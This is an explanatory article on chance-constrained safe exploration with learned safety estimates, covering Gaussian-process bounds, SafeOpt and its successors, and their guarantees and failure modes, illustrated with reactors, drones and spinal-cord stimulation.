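# Chance-constrained safe exploration with learned safety estimates

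## What does it mean to require that every action be safe with high probability?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about a system by acting on it when some of the possible actions would do damage, as when an engineer tunes a machine or a robot learns to carry a load. The explorer does not know in advance which actions are dangerous, and the most direct way to find out is to try them. Under a *chance constraint*, the explorer may take an action only if that action is safe with at least a stated probability, such as 99%. The explorer estimates each action's probability of being safe using a model fitted to the results so far, and the model can be wrong.

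### The terms, with a reactor as the example

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) mentions, as a typical case, a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical limit during tuning. Suppose the reactor's controller has a few adjustable settings, and an engineer wants to find ones that yield more product. Each trial means running the reactor once with new settings and recording the peak temperature. The engineer knows the critical temperature but not which settings would reach it.

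An *action*, written x, is whatever the explorer tries next, here one choice of settings. (An action whose purpose is to gain information is also a *query*.) The *safety function* q gives the true safety value of every action. In the reactor, q(x) is the gap between the critical temperature and the peak that x produces, in tens of degrees. An action is safe when q(x) is at least the *threshold* h, which is zero here. A *violation* is an action that the explorer takes and that turns out to be unsafe. Since nobody knows q, the explorer works from a *safety estimate*, a learned prediction of q(x) or of the probability that x is safe. The chance constraint then reads

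P(q(x) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − α

where alpha (α) is the tolerated probability of violation for a single action.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, use nearly the same definitions and distinguish safety from feasibility. For example, a batch that misses a purity standard is infeasible and wastes a trial, while one that damages the vessel is unsafe. They also limit the number of violations allowed during exploration, often to zero.

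Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use a probability model to help pick each trial, has a "constrained" and a "safe" version. According to *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026), the constrained version requires only that the final answer satisfy the limits, while the safe version requires every trial along the way to satisfy them with high probability. Both versions may compute the same probability but use it differently. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) score each candidate by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of meeting the constraint, so a candidate with a 60% chance of failing can still win if the possible gain is large. This is fine for cookie recipes, their running example, but unsuitable for running a reactor. A safe method instead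 rules out any candidate whose probability of meeting the constraint is too low, however large the possible gain.

### Where the idea comes from

Chance constraints are much older than learned safety estimates. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, scheduled the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. According to a later account by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Standard Oil of New Jersey had a policy of meeting all demand, but some weather would require more oil than it could supply, as had already happened several times. An early model treated nature as an opponent in a game, which meant planning as if the weather had a "clairvoyant malevolence" that it lacks. Its replacement required the policy to hold with a stated high probability. Charnes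 and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned this approach into a general method for planning under uncertainty.

The classical method starts from a known probability distribution for whatever is uncertain. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because an explorer with a learned safety estimate doesn't know that distribution.

### Computing the probability

Most work on safe tuning gets its estimate from a *Gaussian process*. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) describes this as a probability distribution over possible curves, whereas ordinary curve fitting returns only one. Before seeing data, the modeller chooses an average curve (often flat) and a *kernel*, a rule for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The correlation is usually stronger when the inputs are closer together. Each measurement then makes curves that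 pass far from it less probable. At every input x, the updated distribution has a mean μ(x), which serves as the best guess, and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how much the curves still vary around that guess. σ(x) is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

A single measurement changes the model's estimates more at settings that are more correlated with the tested one. Suppose the model starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the engineer measures a gap of 2 (twenty degrees) with a noise variance of 0.1. At a setting whose correlation with the tested one is 0.9, the new mean is 0.9 × 2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.64 and the new variance is 1 − 0.9² / 1.1 ≈ 0.26, a standard deviation of 0.51. At a setting with correlation 0.5, the new mean is 0.91 and the new standard deviation is 0.88.

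At any single input, the model's belief about q(x) is a normal distribution, so the probability of safety is the area above the threshold:

P(q(x) ≥ h) = Φ((μ(x) − h) / σ(x))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Gelbart and colleagues compute their constraint probabilities this way. After the single measurement above, the probability is 0.9993 for the nearby setting and 0.85 for the more distant one. It would stay at 0.5 for a setting uncorrelated with the tested one.

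Later in the campaign, suppose the model gives a new setting a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is 2.4, and Φ(2.4) is about 0.992. With α = 0.01 the setting narrowly passes, because 99% requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. Only the ratio matters, so a setting with a mean gap of just five degrees and a standard deviation of two degrees would score slightly better (2.5), since its uncertainty is smaller relative to its gap.

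An equivalent test uses *confidence bounds*, lower and upper limits meant to contain the true safety function with a stated probability. The explorer computes the lower bound μ(x) − 2.33σ(x), which is 0.035 in the example, and takes the action if the bound is at least h.

### Ignorance and real randomness

The standard deviation of 0.5 could represent either real variation or a lack of knowledge, and the cookie example shows the difference. A food company wants a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. This percentage describes variation among tasters, which would remain however many the company tested. But the company has only run a finite taste test, so it doesn't know the true share who like the cookie. Gelbart and colleagues therefore also require the company to be confident, to a level it chooses, that the true share is at least 95%. This second probability reflects uncertainty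 that the company can reduce with more testing.

In the reactor, two runs at the same setting will reach slightly different peaks. Let q(x) be the average gap at setting x. Stenger and colleagues distinguish the variance of the model's belief about q(x), σ², from the variance of the next measured outcome, σ² + σₙ², where σₙ is the run-to-run noise. If σₙ is 0.3, the standard deviation for the next run is √(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.58, and the probability that this run stays under the limit is 0.980, so the setting that passed at 99% now fails. The engineer therefore has to decide whether the constraint applies to the average behaviour of a setting or to the outcome of the next run, and should choose the next run if the vessel could burst.

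Repetition makes the difference much larger. If the whole 0.5 is ignorance about a fixed value, the setting is either safe on every run or unsafe on every run, so the chance that 100 repeats are all safe is still 0.992. If the engineer instead knows the average exactly and the whole 0.5 is independent run-to-run variation, the chance of 100 safe runs falls to about 0.44.

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, consider this problem for a robot that picks up a payload of unknown mass. The mass stays the same throughout the episode, while new small disturbances occur at each step. They criticise an earlier method for replacing the unknown parameters with independent random increments, which ignores that a wrong guess about the mass is wrong in the same direction at every step.

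In some problems, the explorer remains uncertain whether an action was safe even after taking it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) addresses constraints with estimated components, where the explorer never observes the true safety value.

### From one action to a hundred

Even if each action has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one violation can be large over many actions. If violations are independent, 100 actions that are each safe with probability 0.99 are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Violations are often not independent when the unknown function is fixed, because a model that is wrong about one setting tends to be wrong about its neighbours as well. The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, does not require independence. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most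 the sum of their separate probabilities. The bound still holds when the explorer chooses each action based on earlier results, provided each action meets its limit given those results.

Let delta (δ) be the tolerated probability that a whole run contains any violation. With δ = 0.05 and 100 actions, an equal split leaves 0.0005 for each action. Every action must then be safe with probability 0.9995, which raises the required margin from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations. The explorer must now reject the example action, which has a margin of 2.4, even though the reactor is unchanged. Trying that setting would require a more certain estimate. If the mean stayed at 1.2, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.36.

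| Actions in the run | Required probability per action | Required margin (standard deviations) | Largest standard deviation allowed at mean 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 2.58 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 3.29 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 3.89 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.999995 | 4.42 | 0.27 |

The margin grows slowly with the length of the run, but only if the normal distribution is accurate far out in its tail, where the explorer has almost no data to check it. The union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary when violations are independent (the exact requirement for each of 100 actions would be 0.99949), but much stricter than necessary when they cluster.

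Practical applications are usually less strict than the table. Stenger and colleagues report that most fix the multiplier in the confidence bounds at a constant such as 2 or 3. Even if the model is exactly right, a multiplier of 3 keeps the union bound under 5% for only about 37 actions, and a multiplier of 2 for only two actions.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for controllers of a humanoid robot and a small drone, which are trained by repeated updates. Its theorem guarantees that any excess over the safety limit stays small across K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed per update. This guaranteed probability falls by δ̄ with each update and reaches zero when K is 1/δ̄. Shrinking δ̄ to compensate takes relatively few extra trial runs, since the number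 needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. Mestres and colleagues say that their practical implementation does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

An equal split requires knowing the length of the run, but Lew and colleagues point out that a robot often does not know how long its task will take. One remedy is to give each action a smaller share of δ than the one before, for instance 6δ/(π²t²) for action number t, so that the shares never add up to more than δ however long the run lasts. However, this severely limits the risk allowed for later actions. With δ = 0.05, the hundredth action may carry a risk of only about three in a million.

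### Four promises that sound alike

"Safe with probability 95%" can mean at least four things, depending on what the probability ranges over.

The test with Φ gives a *per-action guarantee under the model's own belief*, meaning that, given the data so far, the model assigns the action at least a 95% chance of being safe. This figure is unreliable if the model's assumptions are wrong. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, prove a guarantee of this kind and test it on a real pendulum. They simulate many functions consistent with the data and treat the true function as one more draw from the same distribution. In their experiments, each new setting is safe with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee holds with confidence 0.999, rather than certainty, because the number of simulated functions is finite. They tuned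 the pendulum for 20 iterations without a violation, which the theorem does not guarantee. Two violations would have been unremarkable at the guaranteed rate, so the result suggests that the bounds were cautious on this pendulum.

A *whole-run guarantee for a fixed unknown function* is much stronger. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, write it as P(safe at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ and contrast it with the usual constraint, P(safe at time t) ≥ 1 − δ for each t separately. Because the true function is fixed, the randomness is in the measurements.

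Methods of this kind can avoid splitting δ among the actions. They construct confidence bounds that contain the true function at every relevant input and at every time, all at once, with probability 1 − δ. Whenever that one event holds, every action whose lower bound clears the threshold is safe, and the length of the run drops out. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe exploration, relies on such bounds. What they demand in exchange is an assumption about how irregular the function can be, usually a numerical limit on its complexity, and Tokmak and colleagues call a tight limit notoriously difficult to obtain in practice. (Where one action limits the next, the explorer must also keep a way back to safety open.)

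Conformal methods set a threshold from *calibration data* (labelled past cases held back from fitting), and they typically guarantee a violation rate only *on average over calibration sets and cases*. Suppose many teams each draw their own calibration data and deploy a system. If half the systems have a violation rate of 2% and half have 8%, the average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds even though half the teams exceed that rate. The guarantee also averages over cases. A system that never fails on the easy nine-tenths of its cases but fails half the time on the remaining tenth also has a violation rate of 5%.

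Finally, a *long-run rate* limits the share of actions that violate the safety constraint over time. An explorer that commits 50 violations in its first 50 actions and none in the next 950 has a rate of 5%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) adopts a closely related requirement, on the probability of safety averaged over the steps of a run, because standard learning algorithms can optimise it directly. Every controller that meets the whole-run requirement also meets this average, but many meet only the average. A long-run rate makes sense for harms that an operator can absorb and repair, but it is of little use for a reactor that the first violation might destroy.

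### Limits on average harm

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, more often limits danger by capping an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a cap on expected total cost among the most popular formulations. Suppose average harm may be at most 1 and any harm above 10 is severe. If 8% of actions cause a harm of 12 and the rest cause none, the average is 0.96 and the system meets the cap. A chance constraint with α = 0.05 rejects the same system because more than 5% of its actions are severe.

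This construction follows *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), which proves that such a case exists whenever the frequency of severe harm multiplied by the severity threshold (here 0.08 × 10 = 0.8) is below the permitted average. The paper is about fine-tuning language models, where good results on many easy prompts can hide large regressions on a few.

Koller and colleagues object that a cap on expected cost still permits arbitrarily large and frequent violations. This is slightly overstated when harms cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm is at most 1, harms above 10 occur in at most 10% of cases, so violations can be very large or very frequent but not both. The objection holds fully when gains can offset losses, as can happen in fine-tuning, where a model may get better on some safety prompts while getting worse on others.

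A limit on expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint if the cost counts violations. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violations. This is the union bound again, since the expected number is the sum of the separate probabilities. A cap of 0.05 expected violations per run therefore keeps at least 95% of runs free of violations, whereas a cap of 5 per 100-action run allows five violations in every run. Which constraint is stricter thus depends on the cap, which helps to explain why *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) can describe the cumulative limit as more lenient while Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter version. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

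A chance constraint limits how often q falls below h, but not how far it falls. For example, if 4% of actions cause a harm of 1,000 and the rest cause none, the constraint at α = 0.05 holds even though the average harm is 40. Where the size of a violation matters, a designer can set several thresholds, with a smaller α for worse outcomes, or cap the average harm as well.

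## How does an explorer enlarge the set of actions it knows to be safe?

An explorer starts with no data, so its model cannot certify any action as safe. Someone has to supply at least one action known to be safe, and the explorer then needs a rule for working outwards from it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposed the rule that many later methods build on, as part of an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of the paper's applications was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. Similar settings tend to have similar effects, so a careful physician would begin close to settings already known to be tolerable. SafeOpt does the same with explicit numbers.

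In the original version a single function measures both how good an action is and how safe it is. The goal is to find the action with the highest q without ever taking one whose q is below the threshold h. (A reactor, where yield and peak temperature are different quantities, needs one of the later versions that model them separately.)

### One round of SafeOpt

The engineer supplies a finite list of possible actions, a kernel, the threshold h, a *seed set* of actions known to be safe, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast q can change. If two actions are a distance d apart, their values of q differ by at most L × d. Each round has five steps.

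1. **Update the bounds.** For every action x, compute μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is a multiplier discussed below. Keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that the lower bound ℓ(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises.
2. **Grow the safe set.** Add an action x' if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.
3. **List the potential maximisers.** These are the safe actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. If the bounds are right, no other safe action can be the best one.
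4. **List the potential expanders.** A safe action x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' outside the safe set. If q(x) turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the safe set would grow.
5. **Take the most uncertain candidate.** Among all maximisers and expanders, take the action with the widest gap between its bounds, measure the result and update the Gaussian process.

The lower bounds determine which actions the explorer may take, and the upper bounds only help it decide which of those are worth trying. Overestimating a lower bound can cause a safety violation, whereas the same error in an upper bound only wastes a trial.

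SafeOpt considers expanders because the actions at the edge of the safe set are often mediocre, and a rule that only seeks high values can pass over them. Sui and colleagues simulated 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each, and compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that takes the certified action with the highest upper bound. Both rules very rarely went below the threshold. But the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't measure the edge actions that would have let it certify better ones as safe. An ordinary optimiser with no safety rule found higher values but took a number of unsafe actions.

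The pattern was similar for film recommendations, where a violation meant recommending a film that the user rated below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations (*The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*) all met that average, but the ordinary optimiser's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

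### An example on a line

Suppose the actions are the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, the seed set contains only 0, L = 2 and h = 0. After a few trials at 0, the bounds on q(0) are 0.5 and 0.58. Since q can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it must stay non-negative for a distance of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which certifies 0.1 and 0.2 as safe.

Suppose the model's bounds are now 0.3 and 0.9 at the point 0.1, and 0.1 and 1.1 at the point 0.2. The best lower bound is 0.5, and all three upper bounds exceed it, so all three points are potential maximisers. To certify the point 0.3, the explorer would need a value of at least 0.2 at the point 0.2, 0.4 at the point 0.1, or 0.6 at the point 0. The model's bounds still allow the first two, so the points 0.1 and 0.2 are also expanders. The interval at the point 0.2 is the widest, so the explorer goes there next.

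| Point measured | Lower bound after the trials | Distance certified | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.5 |

The third row adds nothing, because the next point is 0.1 away. To certify 0.6, the explorer would need a value of at least 0.2 at 0.5, 0.4 at 0.4, 0.6 at 0.3, or 0.8 at 0.2. If the true values are 0.12, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.72, further trials will push each upper bound below the required value, and expansion on this grid will stop for good, even if 0.6 is safe. A finer grid would help a little, because with a spacing of 0.05, the lower bound of 0.1 at 0.5 would certify 0.55.

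Suppose that the points 0.6 to 0.8 are unsafe, and that q is positive again from 0.9 onwards and reaches 1.0 at the point 1.4. SafeOpt will settle on 0.2, with a value of 0.72, and never try 1.4, however many trials it runs. Let x be a safe point on the near side of the gap, z an unsafe point inside it and x' a point on the far side. Because q(z) is below h and q cannot change faster than L allows, q(x) − L·d(x, z) must also be below h. The point x' is farther from x than z is, so q(x) − L·d(x, x') is lower still, and a trial at x cannot certify x' as safe. On a line, a single unsafe point therefore stops the explorer from certifying any point beyond it. With two or more settings to adjust, the explorer may find a way around the unsafe points, but it still cannot reach a safe region that they surround completely.

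### How wide the bounds must be

The multiplier β has to be large enough for the bounds to hold everywhere throughout the run. The formula now most common in analyses of SafeOpt, according to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, comes from a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

β_t = ‖q‖ + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The term ‖q‖ is the norm of the safety function, which measures how large and how irregular the function is relative to the chosen kernel. If the kernel gives every action a variance of 1, a function that equals 2 at some action has a norm of at least 2. If the function also equals −2 at a neighbouring action whose correlation with the first is 0.9, its norm is at least 8.9, because so sharp a drop is very unusual under that kernel. Nobody knows the true norm, so the user has to supply an upper limit for it.

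The measurement noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and δ is the tolerance for the whole run, introduced earlier.

The remaining term, γ_{t−1}, is the *maximum information gain*, the most information that any t − 1 measurements could provide about the function, measured as mutual information under the model. With prior and noise variances of 1, ten measurements provide about 3.5 nats if the function's values at the measured actions are uncorrelated, and about 1.2 if they are perfectly correlated. Kernels that allow wiggly functions make values at different actions less correlated, so they have a larger γ and need wider bounds.

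With a norm of 2, R = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 7.3. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises it only to 8.1, but doubling the norm raises it to 9.3. So a user can ask for a much smaller failure probability without raising the multiplier much, but guessing a high norm to be cautious raises it considerably.

Sui and colleagues used an earlier formula, in which the multiplier is the square root of 2B + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B is a limit on the squared norm. For the same inputs, it gives a multiplier of about 1,150 at the hundredth action. With bounds that wide, an explorer could certify almost no actions as safe, so the theorem's practical use depends heavily on the improved formula.

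### Why the certified actions are safe

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, write out the safety proof for the expansion rule, and it is short. Assume that the bounds are valid, so that q lies between ℓ and u everywhere and at all times. The seed actions are safe by assumption. Suppose that every action in the safe set at one round is safe, and consider a new action x that enters at the next round. It enters because some z in the earlier set passed the test, which gives

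h ≤ ℓ(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ q(x)

The first inequality is the expansion rule, the second holds because the lower bound is valid, and the third follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant. So x is safe, and by induction so is every action that enters the set.

The argument therefore fails only if the bounds fail, which happens with probability at most δ over the whole run. But if the bounds fail at one action, the explorer may use that action to certify several others, so one mistake can lead to multiple violations.

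### What the theorem guarantees

An explorer that cannot cross gaps may not find the best safe action overall, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best action in the *reachable safe set*. Suppose the explorer learns q to within ε at every action in the seed set. It can then certify any action x' for which q(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h at some x in the set. Adding these actions and repeating the process until the set stops growing gives the reachable set. In the example above, it runs from 0 to 0.5 when ε is zero, and from 0 to 0.4 when ε is 0.2. If the bounds are valid, SafeOpt's safe set never extends beyond the reachable set for ε = 0.

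The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- No action in the run is a violation.
- After a finite number of trials, the action with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best action in the reachable set for that ε.

The engineer can stop once the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders is no wider than ε, because the second statement then applies.

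The theorem's upper limit on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable actions, and it at least quadruples when ε halves. For the six reachable points in the example, with ε = 0.1, noise of standard deviation 1 and the multiplier of 7.3, the limit is more than four million trials. It is a poor guide to how long a real run would take. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) compare safe methods in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* and note that loose constants affect all the existing guarantees, which makes it hard to use the theory to choose between algorithms.

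The safety half of the theorem assumes that the seed actions are safe, that L is at least as large as the true rate of change, that the function's norm under the chosen kernel is finite and does not exceed the user's limit, and that the noise behaves as described. It also assumes that the function does not change over time. Sui and colleagues mention that this last assumption is doubtful for their own patients, whose response to stimulation may improve over the course of treatment.

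### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first test of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. SafeOpt tuned the controller that moves the drone along one horizontal direction. This controller sets the drone's pitch from its distance to the target position and its velocity, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a *gain*. An action was a choice of the two gains. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the score penalised errors in position, unwanted motion and control effort.

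They allowed 10,000 combinations of gains, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. They started with both gains at −0.4, which gave a poor but stable controller. Lowering the gains further would have made it unstable. They counted a controller as safe if its score stayed above a threshold defined relative to 95% of the initial controller's cost. A threshold equal to the initial performance would have left no margin for certifying neighbouring gains. The score can stand in for stability because an unstable drone almost always flies badly enough to score very low.

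Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the Lipschitz constant from the algorithm, because they considered it one more number to tune. They instead certified any pair of gains whose lower bound on performance was above the threshold, with β fixed at 2. To check whether a candidate was an expander, they updated the model as if they had measured the upper bound there, then checked whether any new gains would pass. Under the model, performance could change a great deal when a gain moved by 0.05 to 0.1. The lower bound was below the threshold far from past trials, so this version also had to explore outwards from the starting point.

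The drone flew 30 trials without going below the threshold. The first three were close together near the starting gains, as the algorithm established a small safe region. It then took larger steps to expand the region, and finally sampled more finely around the best gains. The tuned controller reached the target quickly and smoothly, while the initial one had performed poorly. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun where the model was most uncertain, with both gains at 0.1, which makes the controller unstable.

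The experiment shows that the method can be practical on real hardware, with few trials and no model of the drone's dynamics. It is weaker evidence about the probability of a violation. A method that violated the constraint in 5% of independent trials would still complete 30 trials without a violation about a fifth of the time. The theorem doesn't bound this probability here either, because fixing β at a constant such as 2 voids its guarantee, as Fiedler and colleagues point out.

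### Spending fewer trials on the boundary

SafeOpt decides whether to expand the safe set or improve the result by comparing the widths of confidence intervals. This works when safety and value are the same function. When they are different functions, such as temperature and yield, SafeOpt compares degrees with kilograms, so its choice depends on the units.

StageOpt, an algorithm by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the run into two stages. In the first, the explorer considers only safety and always takes the most uncertain expander. In the second, it uses any standard method to optimise value within the safe set. StageOpt can handle several safety functions, and an action must pass the test for all of them. In simulations with 30 combinations of functions and 10 starting points for each, its safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it generally reached a good action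 sooner. Sui and colleagues also tested the constrained optimiser of Gelbart and colleagues, dividing δ equally among the trials in a run to give it a comparable whole-run guarantee. This made the optimiser so cautious that it failed to find the best action.

They then used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials of gripping over ten weeks. None of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and from about the 400th trial its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice. The result comes from a single patient and may not carry over to others.

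The drawbacks of StageOpt are that its first stage does not search for good actions and that someone has to decide when that stage ends. In the simulations, it ended once the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 of the 100 trials at the latest.

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) object that SafeOpt and StageOpt explore the entire boundary of the safe region, even where it has no bearing on the goal. They propose GoOSE, an add-on to an optimiser that does not account for safety. GoOSE checks each action the optimiser proposes against two sets. The *pessimistic* set contains the actions certified by the lower bounds, as in SafeOpt. The *optimistic* set contains every action that the explorer could still certify if the true values equalled the upper bounds minus a tolerance ε.

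If the optimiser proposes an action in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows it. If the action is outside the optimistic set, GoOSE removes it from consideration and the optimiser proposes another. Otherwise, GoOSE measures safe actions that could help to certify the proposal, or an intermediate action leading towards it, until it can accept or reject the proposal.

On the line from the earlier example, an optimiser that proposes 0.2 can proceed as soon as 0.2 is certified, without investigating 0.5. If the optimiser proposes 1.4, GoOSE first measures points near the edge. Once the upper bounds there are too low to certify 0.6, GoOSE drops 1.4 and every other point beyond the gap.

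In simulations in one and two dimensions, GoOSE approached the best reachable action in fewer trials than SafeOpt or StageOpt. The advantage was clearer in two dimensions, where more of the boundary is irrelevant. Its safety guarantee and worst-case number of trials have the same form as theirs, but it would need that many trials only if the optimiser's proposals forced it to explore everything. The savings depend on the quality of the optimiser and on a rule of thumb for ranking intermediate actions, both of which the user must supply. GoOSE also can't leave the reachable set. Turchetta and colleagues extend GoOSE to problems where each action limits which actions can follow.

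### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's trial takes time, and an operator can often intervene before the robot fails. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the option of intervening to test controllers that nobody has certified as safe. If the robot gets too close to the edge of the set of states from which it is known to be able to recover, control switches to a *backup policy*, a cautious controller already known to work from that state.

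The explorer must first learn where the backup policies work, so GoSafe has three stages. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt, always starting the robot from the same state. Next it also varies the starting state and learns which controllers are safe from which states. Finally it tries uncertified controllers from anywhere in the range, and switches to a backup whenever the robot's state reaches the border of the region covered in the second stage. If a trial finishes without such a switch, its controller joins the safe set, even if it lies on the far side of a gap, and SafeOpt can expand from there.

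Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven rotating arm with a freely swinging pole that the controller must keep upright. The first stage took 20 trials and found the best controller in the initial safe region. SafeOpt would have stopped there. The second stage took another 100 trials. In the third, the backup policy cut most trials short, but the explorer eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell. A constrained optimiser that tolerates failures found a similar controller in each of two runs, one with 28 trials and 10 failures, the other with 18 trials and 7 failures.

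GoSafe therefore took several times as many trials to avoid those failures, and on this pendulum the second region was barely worth the search. The extra trials would be easier to justify on a robot that breaks when it falls. The method also needs sensors that track the state quickly enough and a danger that builds up slowly enough for a backup to prevent it, which rules out a drug with an irreversible effect. Even in theory, GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller (with probability 1 − δ and up to a tolerance) only if that controller keeps the robot within the region of states from which the explorer can learn to recover. A controller that performs best by swinging briefly outside this region would trigger the backup every time.

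Amani and colleagues take a different approach that requires more knowledge at the start. Suppose q is a parabola on a line, safe at both ends and unsafe in the middle. Three distinct safe points on the left, measured often enough, determine the whole curve, so the explorer can certify the right-hand end as safe without sampling the unsafe middle. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, samples at random from a larger seed set until the model is accurate everywhere, then begins to optimise. It uses no Lipschitz constant, and its benchmark is the best action that is safe by a margin of ε, wherever that action lies.

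The seed set must be varied enough to determine the function. The number of actions this takes grows in proportion to the number of adjustable settings for a linear constraint, but roughly exponentially for the squared exponential kernel, the most common smooth kernel. In simulations by Amani and colleagues, SGP-UCB did better than SafeOpt and StageOpt when the seed set was large enough, but poorly when it was small. SGP-UCB also relies more heavily on the model, because the explorer certifies actions on the far side of the gap without having measured anything near them.

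## Why do learned safety estimates fail, and what repairs them?

The safety proof for SafeOpt requires valid lower bounds, a large enough Lipschitz constant and a function that doesn't change between rounds. If any of these conditions fails, a certified action may be unsafe. Other errors invalidate the simpler argument for trusting a screen on new cases after testing it on past ones.

| Source of error | What it breaks |
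|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow | The lower bound can lie above the true value |
| Norm limit too low | The computed multiplier β is too small, so the intervals are too narrow |
| Wrong kernel or length scale | The mean and standard deviation are wrong before β multiplies anything |
| Mis-stated noise | The model trusts its readings too much, and β is too small |
| Drift | An action that was safe in an earlier round may no longer be safe |
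| Wrong safety labels | The bounds close in on the wrong value |
| Too few examples of failures | A clean record does not imply a low violation rate |
| Selection by the explorer | The rate among all approved actions does not hold for the chosen ones |

### Constants in place of the computed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the constant 2 under conditions that favoured the model, fitting it with the same kernel that had generated the test functions.

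They first generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each, and checked whether the bounds contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the functions.

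With that average, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 4,450, so for most functions the bounds must have either nearly always held or nearly always failed. The design probably explains part of this, because all the measurements were at inputs between 0 and 1 but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2, leaving three quarters of the range without data. Far from the data, the bounds are −2 and 2, so a function that goes outside them there will break them in every data set. SafeOpt doesn't jump that far from its past trials, so we can infer little from the 27% figure about how often it would take an unsafe action.

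In the second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points, with a threshold slightly below the function's average. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. Violations occurred in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2.
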